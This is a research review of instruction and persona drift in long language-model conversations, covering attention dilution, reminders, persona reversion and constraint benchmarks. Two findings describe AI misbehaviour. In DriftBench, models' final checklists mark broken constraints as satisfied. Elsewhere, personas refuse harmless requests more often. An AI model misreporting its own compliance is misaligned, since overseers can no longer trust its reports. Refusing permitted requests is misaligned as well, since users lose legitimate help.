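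Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a test closer to ordinary use. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and told it to list 100 answers, one letter per line. Because only four or five letters were possible, they could read the model's exact probability for each letter at every line instead of estimating it from samples.

With Llama 3.1 8B and questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then leveled off. A level average doesn't prove that the model has become a martingale, since a chain at its stationary distribution also has one. But Kim and colleagues also fixed the opening answers of a list and compared the model's probabilities for the next answer with its average probabilities ten answers later. If the opening answers were losing their influence, the two should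 differ. The gap was large at the start of the list and shrank as the list grew, for both Llama and OLMo 3 7B.

They suggest that the answers already on the list show how uncertain the model is. If the model strongly favors one answer, the list repeats one letter, and if it doesn't, the list is mixed. On this account, after a few lines the list summarizes the model's own probabilities, and rereading it keeps later answers close to them.

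The drift almost disappeared when they started the list with five "seed" answers, which they got by asking the same model the question separately in the normal way. The seeds also changed how often the model was right. The table compares the accuracy of the most common answer across the lists with the accuracy of the model's normal answer. ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and TinyMMLU is a 100-question sample from a broad knowledge test.

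| | List without seeds | List with five seeds | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 62.6% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TinyMMLU | 46.0% | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, ARC-Challenge | 63.8% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, TinyMMLU | 44.0% | 54.0% | 52.2% |

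Kim and colleagues interpret the probabilities that a list settles on as the model's true belief. This is hard to accept for lists without seeds. Their answers were 50% accurate, while the model gets 78% of questions right when asked normally, so it presumably doesn't believe the answers in those lists. The normal answer is also the closest thing here to default behavior. The lists without seeds therefore settled away from the default, and it took answers from outside the list to bring them back. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it was long and included sample lists of letters that could have influenced the model from the first line. A larger model, OLMo 3.1 32B, showed the same pattern, scoring 56% on CommonsenseQA without seeds and 75% with five seeds.

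The prompt also told the models to draw each answer independently and to ignore the ones before it. A model that fully followed this instruction would not have drifted, so the early drift occurred despite favorable conditions, and the later stability may be partly due to the instruction. The history was also short, since a list of 100 letters takes up only a few hundred tokens, far fewer than a long persona conversation.

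Kim and colleagues then trained both 7-to-8-billion-parameter models to give the same probabilities at the start of a list as they would give a few lines later. The training used only CommonsenseQA questions, but the drift decreased on all three tests. Training can therefore largely remove the early drift, at least for lists of letters.

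## How a standing instruction loses influence and what restores it

An instruction can lose influence even though it is part of the model's input for every reply. The usual explanation is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw information from earlier text.

Most current models are transformers, which process text in layers, each with several attention heads. Before the model writes a token, a head gives every earlier token $j$ a score $z_j$ and turns the scores into weights:

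$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The head then passes on a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. The weights add up to 1, so each new token takes some weight away from the others.

Suppose the instruction has $P$ tokens, $t$ tokens have followed it, and each instruction token scores $b$ higher than the rest. The instruction's share of the head's attention is then

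$$\pi = \frac{P e^{b}}{P e^{b} + t}$$

With $P = 100$ and no advantage ($b = 0$), the instruction's share of attention is 50% after 100 tokens of conversation, 9% after 1,000 and 1% after 10,000. If each instruction token gets ten times the weight of a conversation token, the shares are 91%, 50% and 9%. So a fixed advantage delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. To keep the share constant, $b$ would have to grow with the logarithm of $t$. The habits stored in the model's weights don't compete for attention in this way.

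### Drift within eight rounds

The early evidence comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. For example, one copy might be told to reply only in French and the other to be very happy. They then went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what a tourist should do in London, and had the chatbot answer that instead. A short program scored each answer, for instance by the probability that it was in French.

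In 200 conversations with LLaMA-2-70B, a chat model from 2023, adherence to the standing instruction fell gradually over eight rounds. The chatbots also gradually began to follow their partner's instruction, which they could only pick up from the partner's messages, so part of the change was movement toward the partner rather than toward the default. Li and colleagues repeated the test with a partner that had no instruction and concluded that the partner's instruction didn't cause the drift. But an uninstructed partner presumably writes like an ordinary assistant, in English, so a chatbot that was told to speak French and stops could be copying that partner or returning to its own default.

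They measured attention in a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, and plotted the results for one attention head over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly flat within each reply and dropped sharply between replies, but the formula above, with a constant $b$, predicts a smooth decline.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. An attention head's output is a weighted average, so in a simplified transformer, the tokens a model writes stay within the narrow range of directions that the system prompt's tokens already occupy. A user's tokens can point elsewhere and widen that range. The argument leaves out much of what a real layer does. Its guarantee that random user tokens will fill the whole space also applies only after about four tokens per dimension. For LLaMA-2-70B, that is about 33,000 tokens, eight times the model's context window. Li and colleagues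 acknowledge that their measurements show only that falling attention and drift occur together.

They also tried raising the system prompt's share of attention directly, with a method called split-softmax. It replaces the share $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights of all other tokens to match. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. They compared this with repeating the system prompt before user messages and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

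All three methods improved adherence and lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, adherence with split-softmax was at least as high as with the other methods. Over 16 turns, split-softmax worked best in the early turns and repetition in the later ones. Guidance did very well in the first round but poorly after that. Perhaps the model's predictions with and without the system prompt had become similar by then, which would leave guidance little difference to exaggerate. The comparison used only five system prompts, in 20 pairings.

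### Whether falling attention causes the drift

Extra attention to an instruction might help even if something other than a loss of attention weakened it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) compared two boosts to the instruction's attention scores. One grew with the logarithm of the text's length, as needed to cancel the dilution of attention, while the other had the same average size but stayed constant. In multi-turn conversations, the growing boost tended to improve adherence, but no more than the constant one did. So extra attention probably helps, but this result gives no reason to think that the decline in attention weakened the instruction. The boost also made models echo the instruction in their replies.

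Xiang's main experiment measured how long a prompt leaves a trace inside a model. The model read two prompts that differed in, say, one word, each followed by the same human-written text, and Xiang compared the model's internal activity at matching points in that text. The difference shrank roughly as

$$t^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.55 \text{ to } 0.7$$

beyond the first layers of trained models. (This $\alpha$ is a rate of decay, not an attention weight.) At $\alpha = 0.6$, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the trace. Two completely unrelated prompts faded at about the same rate as two that differed by a word.

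The prompt's influence also faded in networks with random weights, but more slowly, because later tokens carried some of the prompt's information forward. Training largely suppressed this indirect transfer. The fading therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to dialogue, and the model need not have learned it from its data.

Xiang agrees with Li and colleagues about the cause but considers attention weights a misleading measure of it. Trained attention heads often put a lot of weight on the first token of a text without drawing much information from it. If that token counts as part of the system prompt, the prompt's share of attention overstates its influence. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses falling attention to the prompt as a warning sign that instructions are losing influence, and the same problem could affect that measure.

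These measurements used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and about 2,000 tokens of text unrelated to the prompt. In a real conversation, the model's earlier replies can also show what the instruction was. A model that has written ten replies in French will probably write the eleventh in French, even if the original instruction no longer has any direct effect. So as the instruction's direct influence fades, the next reply depends more on whether the earlier ones followed it.

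*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) distinguishes dilution from another possible cause, "attention pollution", in which earlier mistakes and distractions interfere with new replies. It proposes rebuilding the context as the conversation proceeds, and *Rhea* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that keeping instructions in a separate memory protects them. But rebuilding the context can remove both irrelevant text and old mistakes, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them caused the problem.

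Within a single conversation, the decline may be sudden rather than gradual. *From Drift to Snap*, a forum post about 50-turn dialogues with Llama 3.1 70B, describes violations as sudden. The sample was small, but sudden violations are compatible with Li and colleagues' smooth curve. If each of 200 chatbots dropped its instruction all at once, at a different round, their average adherence would still decline gradually.

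### Taking the instruction away

Fraile Navarro found that the software had been dropping the agent Paul's persona, but only after testing another explanation. Paul received regular automated messages, called heartbeats, that prompted it to check whether anything needed doing, and Fraile Navarro first suspected that their repetition had slowly displaced the persona. 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident, produced no failures.

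The main experiment varied whether the software sent the persona on every turn or only on the first, and how many heartbeats the agent received before a human wrote to it, from 1 to 15. An agent failed if it answered with the heartbeat's acknowledgment code, didn't recognize that the user was writing to it on Discord, or treated Paul as a third party.

| Heartbeats | Failures, persona sent every turn | Failures, persona sent on first turn only |
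|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 0 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| 15 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

If each heartbeat weakened the persona a little, more heartbeats should have caused more failures, but they didn't. The flat rate in the right-hand column is weak evidence because all ten agents had already failed after one heartbeat, so the rate could not rise. The left-hand column is a better test because ordinary chat software also sends the system prompt every time. But only five of those sessions had 15 heartbeats, and zero failures in five sessions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 45%.

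Fifteen heartbeats probably also add little text compared with a system prompt of about 45,000 characters, so the persona's share of attention would hardly have fallen. The experiment is evidence against the idea that repetition quickly erodes a persona, but we can't learn much from it about a short instruction followed by 75,000 tokens of interview, as in the Lestat conversation.

Restoring the persona worked immediately, despite the heartbeats in the history. All ten agents that had it restored for the human's message answered normally. In another test, all five agents that had been speaking of Paul in the third person returned to the first person within the same conversation.

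The history could also sustain the persona without the system prompt. When a human exchange full of references to Paul's persona came before the first turn without the system prompt, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. When a single heartbeat came before that turn instead, eight out of ten did. This fits the idea that a model treats its earlier replies as evidence about who it is, although the two kinds of exchange differed in both who was writing and how much they said about Paul.

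Recovery in conversation was less reliable. When the user contradicted a confused agent, it resumed normal conversation in 13 of 37 cases. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way who the user was talking to. One answered primarily as Paul, whereas all 17 agents that still had the persona in their system prompt did so.

The others identified themselves as Claude. They may have reverted to the model's default, or they may have been following the system prompt that remained. That prompt came from Claude Code, the software running the agent, and Fraile Navarro describes Claude as the identity of both the software and the model. A system prompt that named a third character would help separate the two explanations. These results also come from one model, Claude Opus 4.5, in one software setup.

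### Whether drift settles at an equilibrium

A third possibility is that drift goes some distance and then stops. Dongre and colleagues write the divergence from GPT-4.1 at turn $t$ as $D_t$ and model it as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is a systematic push or pull that depends on the current divergence, $\eta_t$ is limited random noise, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium $D^*$ is the level at which the expected change is zero. If $g_t$ raises low values and lowers high ones, the divergence settles around $D^*$, much as the coin chain with an anchor settled at its plateau, and reminders should lower that level.

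To estimate the equilibrium, they fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t, \qquad \hat{D}^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

The slope $b$ was negative for every model, which they interpret as a restoring force.

But pure noise also produces a negative slope. Suppose each $D_t$ is an independent random draw with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so that nothing connects one turn to the next. Then

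$$b = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(D_{t+1} - D_t,\ D_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(D_t)} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = -1$$

The intercept $a$ is $\mu$, so the estimated "equilibrium" is just the average. $D_t$ contributes half the variance of the changes, so the line has an $R^2$ of 0.5. More generally, if a fraction $\varphi$ of any deviation carries over to the next turn, then $b = \varphi - 1$ and $R^2 = (1-\varphi)/2$, so any series that stays around a constant level will have a negative slope.

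| Model | Condition | Slope $b$ | $R^2$ | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No reminders | −0.96 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reminders | −1.25 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No reminders | −1.05 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reminders | −1.01 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reminders | −1.43 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reminders | −2.44 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

Three of the six slopes are within 0.05 of −1, and two of those have an $R^2$ of 0.49, which is almost exactly what noise would give. A slope of −1 means a deviation is gone by the next turn. A gradual pull toward a resting point would leave part of the deviation and give a slope between −1 and 0, such as the −2/3 of the anchored coin chain.

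The reminder results in the table are mixed. The 70B model's estimated equilibrium rose with reminders. For the 8B model with reminders, the fitted line multiplies any deviation from equilibrium by $1 + b = -1.44$ at each turn, so the deviation would change sign and grow, moving the model away from the estimated equilibrium of 17.6. The measure also seems noisy, because GPT-4.1 is its own reference here and its divergence should be zero but isn't.

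The fitted slopes therefore add little to the earlier evidence against runaway error, and distance from GPT-4.1 can't show whether a model has returned to its own default. A more direct measure would compare a model with itself:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_t(\cdot \mid \text{instruction, history})\ \|\ q_t(\cdot \mid \text{history})\big)$$

where $q_t$ is the model's prediction at turn $t$. If this fell toward zero, the instruction would no longer be making any difference beyond what it had already contributed to the history. Classifier-free guidance already computes both predictions. This wouldn't replace the uninstructed baseline conversation, since a persona can live on in the history alone.

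Dongre and colleagues' direct comparisons of conversations with and without reminders are more convincing than the fitted equilibria. In one set, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer and the goal, and its ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. In a rewriting task with a word limit, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the limit at turns 2 and 3, then kept to it after a reminder at turn 4. The user had been asking for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote, so at least some of that drift came from following the user's requests.

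### When to remind a model, and of what

Leins and colleagues compared types of reminder in 1,200 conversations between a simulated student with ADHD and a friend. Some students received a two-sentence reminder to stick to their persona, and others received the full persona description again. The software sent these either at three fixed points in 28 turns or whenever the student's symptoms had moved too far from their initial level. For the last group, a separate model compared the student's recent symptoms with the initial ones and wrote advice on what to show more or less of.

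Four models rated the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline from the second rating onward.

| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Slowing of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
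| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific advice, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Giving reminders only after drift had no clear advantage over giving them on a fixed schedule. One reason may be that the drift threshold was easy to cross, so students reminded after drift typically got at least as many reminders as those on the schedule. The full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder overall, but the difference wasn't statistically clear at either symptom level alone.

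The software showed each reminder for only one reply, then removed it. On the fixed schedule, the average rating rose by 0.8 points when the full persona text had just reappeared and fell by 5.2 points when it hadn't. Some of that difference reflects a steep early drop before any reminder, but the persona text seems to work mainly while it is recent in the conversation.

Repeating the persona description in full didn't bring the symptoms close to their original level, which suggests that distance from the description wasn't the whole problem. Even in separate runs with five repetitions instead of three, the last rating was 13.6. The ratings stayed low partly because each one covered two of the student's replies and the reminder affected only one. The rest of the gap may be because the model continued the pattern in the history, which by then contained many replies from a student with milder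 symptoms. Specific advice counteracts that history by identifying which symptoms have become too weak.

However, the 87% is probably too high, because the model that wrote the advice saw scores for the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated and could tailor its advice to them. Even with this help, the symptoms declined.

Without reminders, they were still declining at turn 28, so drift that seems to level off within ten turns in one setting may continue much longer in another. In the customer conversations, the other side's questions about orders or flights may have kept bringing up the goal, while the student's friend never mentioned the assigned persona.

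### Supplying the instruction at every token

One can apply an instruction inside the model instead of repeating it in the text. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small add-on network that processes an instruction separately and adjusts the model's internal activity at every token. The add-on is meant to control how strongly a model follows the instruction, and one test measured its effect over ten turns. Lu and colleagues' activation capping also acts on internal activity, but it is meant to keep a model near its default character.

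Gemma 2 9B was instructed to work a concept, such as superhero stories, into its answers to ten requests. Two other models scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. When the instruction appeared only in the first user message, the score fell from 1.44 at turn 1 to 0.64 at turn 2 and 0.20 at turn 10, close to the 0.16 measured without any instruction. The score covers only the concept, so the later answers may still have differed from uninstructed ones in other ways.

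Most of the fall came in a single turn, which seems too fast for dilution alone to explain. The model may have treated the instruction as applying only to the first request, since it came in that user message rather than in a system prompt. Repeating the instruction in every user message kept the score at 1.27 at turn 10.

With the add-on and no instruction in the text, the score started at 1.55 and fell to 0.69 by turn 10. That is much better than with one instruction at the start, but still a large decline, even though the add-on kept the instruction available at full strength for every token. A growing conversation can therefore weaken an instruction's effect even when the instruction doesn't get further away.

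The decline here happened at least partly because the add-on had been trained only on single replies. Its developers retrained it with one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the requests. The retrained add-on's overall score, which combines the concept with fluency and relevance to the request, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over ten turns, while the original's had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. Li and colleagues had suspected that chatbots generally have a similar mismatch between training on single exchanges and use in long conversations.

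The same training didn't help a second version, which changed the model's weights and took the concept from a line of text at the start of its first reply. It still lost the concept from turn 2 onward, and its overall score was 0.12 at turn 10. It kept the concept through turn 10 when the line appeared at the start of every reply.

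## Personas and constraints in long conversations

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested whether models return to their default behavior when an instruction stops having much effect. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of what models drift toward as they lose a persona. It covered seven models, eight personas and a baseline with no persona, and the Lestat conversations came from it.

The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small and a large version of each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. The personas were fictional characters with strong personalities, such as Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and HAL 9000, the spaceship computer that turns against its crew.

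### The same questions at ten points in a conversation

Each model first held a set of long conversations. In half of them, the user interviewed the character for 102 rounds, asking about its childhood, job and favorite book. In the other half, the user sent 102 messages that real people had written to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. Each conversation ran twice, with the messages in a different order each time, for a total of 36 conversations per model, including the baseline.

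The replies in these conversations are hard to compare, because a model might sound more like Gaston when the question is about hunting than when it is about kidneys. So the experimenters cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from 0 to 102 rounds, and placed the part before the cut in front of every question from several standard tests. The model answered each test question as the next message in the conversation, with the persona still in its system prompt. Its answer didn't go back into the conversation, so one question couldn't influence another. The score after $k$ rounds is

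$$M(p,k) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f_\theta(p, h_k, x)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of test questions, $h_k$ is the first $k$ rounds of conversation and $s$ scores one answer. Because the questions are the same for every $k$, any change in the score must come from the history. For the baseline, $p$ is empty and $h_k$ is the uninstructed model's own conversation.

One test was a 44-question interview that measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Others contained questions about the character's life and general tasks such as converting a decimal number to binary. IFBench tested whether the model followed precise constraints on the form of an answer. XSTest mixed harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python script. A program scored IFBench, and another language model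 judged everything else.

| | Interviews with the character | Practical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in character during the conversation | Clearly worse only in the last rounds | Clearly worse from about round 7 |
| Personality traits | Closer to the baseline | Closer still |
| Answers about the character's life | Worse | Worse |
| General tasks | Improve to the baseline's level | Improve, then decline along with the baseline |
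| Refusing harmful requests | More often, reaching or passing the baseline | More often, approaching the baseline |
| Refusing harmless requests | More often | Less often |

The two kinds of conversation still differed when the experimenters compared ones with the same number of tokens, so the longer practical answers don't fully explain the difference.

### Why approaching the baseline is stronger evidence

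We can't tell from falling fidelity alone what a persona is drifting toward. Suppose we score two traits from 0 to 1, and two models start perfectly in character but drift in different ways. The numbers here are invented, and the distances are averages over the two traits.

| | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Distance from character | Distance from default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
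| The uninstructed model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model that has softened | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model that has become very anxious | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Both models have lost the same amount of fidelity, but only the softened one has moved toward the default. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, on the five real traits, the distance from the character grew and the distance from the baseline shrank, as with the softened model.

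They also compared the wording of the answers, which doesn't require a judge. They used a data-mining program to find sets of words that distinguished each persona's answers from the baseline's before any conversation had taken place. For Gemini as Gaston, "Magnificent" marked the persona, and "As", "an" and "AI" together marked the baseline. Over the conversations, the persona's marks became rarer and the baseline's became more common. A change in answer length can't explain this, because it would have moved both counts in the same direction.

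The program searched again for distinguishing patterns after the full 102-round conversations and found 41% fewer than at the start (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%). So the personas had moved toward the way the uninstructed model answers in a fresh chat, and had also become harder to tell apart from the uninstructed model after an equally long conversation. Both changes would be expected from reversion, but it was far from complete, since the second search still found more than half as many patterns as the first.

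The researchers say the model returns to its baseline behavior because the persona is diluted and the model has "strong pretrained priors". But the baseline is the post-trained assistant, so they found a return to that assistant's behavior, not to pretraining text.

Larger models drifted less. In a regression with three size levels (the small models, the large ones and Gemini), each step up reduced the loss of the persona on questions about the character by about 18 percentage points and the rise in refusals of harmful requests by about 9 points. This is consistent with a single process that replaces the persona with the default, since models that keep more of the persona should also gain less of the default's caution. However, the larger models' personas were closer to the baseline on refusals in general, which left less room for a rise.

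### Refusals that don't fit

Harmless requests are an exception. Personas at first refused them more often than the baseline did. In practical conversations, these refusals became less common, and explanations like the baseline's often replaced them. In interviews, refusals became more common, even though the baseline refuses less.

Some of these refusals seem to come from the persona itself. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemini playing Juno MacGuff, a sarcastic teenager, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address because Juno was "not some Disney character's personal assistant". After as many rounds, the uninstructed model explained where Minnie lives in the cartoons. The increase in refusals was largest for questions seeking information about public or fictional people, which a character being interviewed might well decline to answer.

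Other refusals do sound like an assistant. Gemma, playing the scheming witch Mary Sibley, at first gave atmospheric advice on staging a massacre for a TV show, but refused after 102 rounds. In interviews, personas sometimes refused harmful requests more often than the baseline. Lestat's refusal to discuss crack may therefore exaggerate the default behavior, while the plain explanation that followed the practical conversation may be closer to it.

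### What else could bring personas and baseline together

In the practical conversations, the personas and the baseline answered the same requests. If models adapt to their users, this alone could make the answers more alike. Some requests also invited the model to break character, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?" A model that answered one of these as an AI could continue to do so in later replies.

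Practical requests caused faster drift, so the user's messages or the replies they prompted must have contributed. A pull from training alone shouldn't depend much on the topic. The interviews are a partial control because the user treated the model as the character throughout. Personality traits still moved toward the baseline in the interviews, but less far.

The persona and baseline conditions also differ in the system prompt and the conversation history, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the remaining gap. Giving the uninstructed model Lestat's history would separate the two effects.

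The gap between personas and the baseline sometimes closes because the baseline changes. On IFBench, personas mostly scored about the same throughout, but in long practical conversations the baseline's accuracy fell to theirs. Anyone looking only at the gap would wrongly conclude that the personas had reverted. Uninstructed models also drift in other settings, as Ding and colleagues found in coding sessions and Lu and colleagues found in therapy-like conversations.

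The judge is unreliable on some tests. One of the experimenters rated 50 answers for each kind of test and compared the ratings with the judge's. They agreed 98% of the time on refusals but only 58% of the time on general tasks, which is barely better than chance for a choice between two answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.12 for general tasks. The apparent improvement on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of reversion. The results for refusals and word patterns are much more reliable.

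Finally, each model had only two conversations of each kind per persona, and hundreds of test questions followed those same two conversations, so one early lapse could affect all the later answers. A single case such as Lestat's is more vulnerable to this than the average over eight personas and seven models, which is fairly robust.

### Constraints over fifty turns

Most benchmarks of long conversations use constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns", because a constraint is simpler than a personality and a judge can check it in every reply. They usually count how often the model breaks the constraint and don't record what it does instead. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), for example, defines decay as the retention score at turn 3 minus the score at turn 12, which would be the same whatever replaced the lost behavior.

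Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, come closer to measuring direction because they removed constraints that models tend to follow anyway. They collected constraints from real chats and kept only those that at least 70% of answers broke when nobody had asked for them. A model that had fully reverted to its default would therefore satisfy such a constraint no more than about 30% of the time.

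When eleven models were given a single constraint in the first turn of a 50-turn conversation, their average accuracy fell by 26% by the last turn. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, lost no more than 12% and was still fairly accurate at turn 50, so it can't have fully reverted. Weaker models' lapses may resemble their default answers, but nobody compared the two. The 30% estimate also comes from small models answering single requests, whereas a proper baseline would come from a 50-turn conversation without the constraint.

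When the user replaced the constraint every ten turns, average accuracy returned to its initial level each time, so a long conversation doesn't stop models from following a new instruction. But accuracy fell faster after each replacement than after the first constraint, perhaps because the history by then contained many replies that followed a different rule.

Accuracy fell by 63% as the user added constraints until there were three. Much of that fall would happen without any drift, because a reply counted as correct only if it satisfied every current constraint. If a model has an independent 80% chance of following each of three constraints, it follows all three only 51% of the time.

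Models can also keep following a constraint after the user withdraws it. In *StateWise* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B satisfied 89% of its current constraints at the first turn and only 65% at the eighth. Yet it still followed withdrawn constraints in 11% of turns, counting only constraints that replies would rarely satisfy by chance. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) focuses on such withdrawn constraints. A pull toward default behavior should make these constraints the easiest to drop, so these cases look more like carryover from earlier turns.

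Lapses from a role don't always last. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* reports 455 turns in which care assistants for older adults departed from their role, grouped into 214 unbroken episodes. The episodes averaged about two turns, which doesn't look like a model settling into its default.

A 2024 study by Yan and colleagues may have observed models drifting back toward their training priors. According to Leins and colleagues, who cite the study, the models gradually forgot users' constraints and eventually returned to their default response patterns.

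### Models that can restate the constraint they are breaking

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested whether models break constraints because they forget them, using a benchmark called DriftBench. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs that each contained five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, the user either said "Continue" or pressed for changes, for example by asking for more novelty or one more component.

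After each of the first five turns, each model had to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation, so its answer didn't enter the main one. These restatements were 97% accurate, and most errors occurred because a length limit cut off Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. This shows that the models could find the constraints and reproduce them, but it didn't test their memory because the brief was still in the context.

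Kruthof then counted the runs in which a model restated the brief correctly but its final proposal stretched or violated at least one hard constraint. The table shows the results under pressure, as judged by two models. The last column is the average share of a brief's constraints that the proposals didn't satisfy, according to a more structured check by Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Runs, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Runs, GPT-5.4 as judge | Constraints not satisfied |
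|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The rates for whole runs depend heavily on the judge and the method. Each brief has at most eight constraints, so if Sonnet failed to satisfy 6.2% of them, at most half of its runs could contain a failure. Yet the same judge found failures in 75% of runs when it scored whole proposals. With Opus as judge, 91% of the runs counted as failures only stretched a constraint. Human raters, who judged a smaller sample, found outright violations in 8% of single-turn proposals and 37% of those written under pressure. This increase is clear but smaller than the highest rates in the table suggest.

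The prompts required a final checklist of constraints. When the checklist included a constraint that the proposal had failed to satisfy, the models almost always marked it as satisfied and never flagged it as broken.

Asking models to go over the brief again after turns 2 and 4 helped some of them. Qwen's rate fell from 55% to 36%, but Llama's only fell from 93% to 92%. If the models had simply lost track of the constraints, going over the brief again should have helped more.

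Smaller models may lose track of their constraints. When *StateWise* had Llama 3.1 8B list its current constraints before each answer, the list was right only 0.3% of the time, and the model followed its constraints less often than it did without the list.

DriftBench shows change in only one direction, with every model's proposals becoming more complex under pressure. But the user had been asking for more components, so the models may have been complying with the latest request. Testing whether they also tend to elaborate would require applying the same pressure without a brief and comparing the proposals.

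### Tasks that arrive one message at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of loss in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one math problem, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user reveals that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

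"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Models performed 39% worse on average when they got an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they got it all at once. When all the pieces were listed in one message, models performed 95% as well as they did with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem.

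They ran each task ten times per model and defined two measures from the scores $S$:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, which is how well the model does in its best runs, fell by 16%, while unreliability, the gap between its best and worst runs, more than doubled. The researchers concluded that models can still do the tasks but often go wrong and don't recover.

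The greater spread is compatible with a strong pull toward one default answer. Such a pull should make the answers in repeated runs more alike, but $U$ measures the spread of scores. Four of the six tasks mark answers only as right or wrong, so $U$ is 0 for a problem the model always solves and 100 for one it solves half the time. Any fall from near-perfect accuracy will raise $U$, even if all the wrong answers are identical.

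The first message in the experiment contains only part of the instruction, so the experiment doesn't test drift away from an initial instruction. A prior could still matter. The models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on those answers. The assumptions presumably reflect what such problems usually look like in the training data. If so, the prior influences the early answers and carryover preserves that influence, whereas in reversion the influence grows over time. One could test this by checking whether the final wrong answers match those the model gives when it sees only the first message.

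Repeating all the pieces of the instruction in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59 to 77, compared with 93 for the original instruction. So the earlier conversation still lowered the score, even when the latest message contained all the information.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a weakness in the models. This is compatible with models making early assumptions, since a model has to guess what an incomplete request means.

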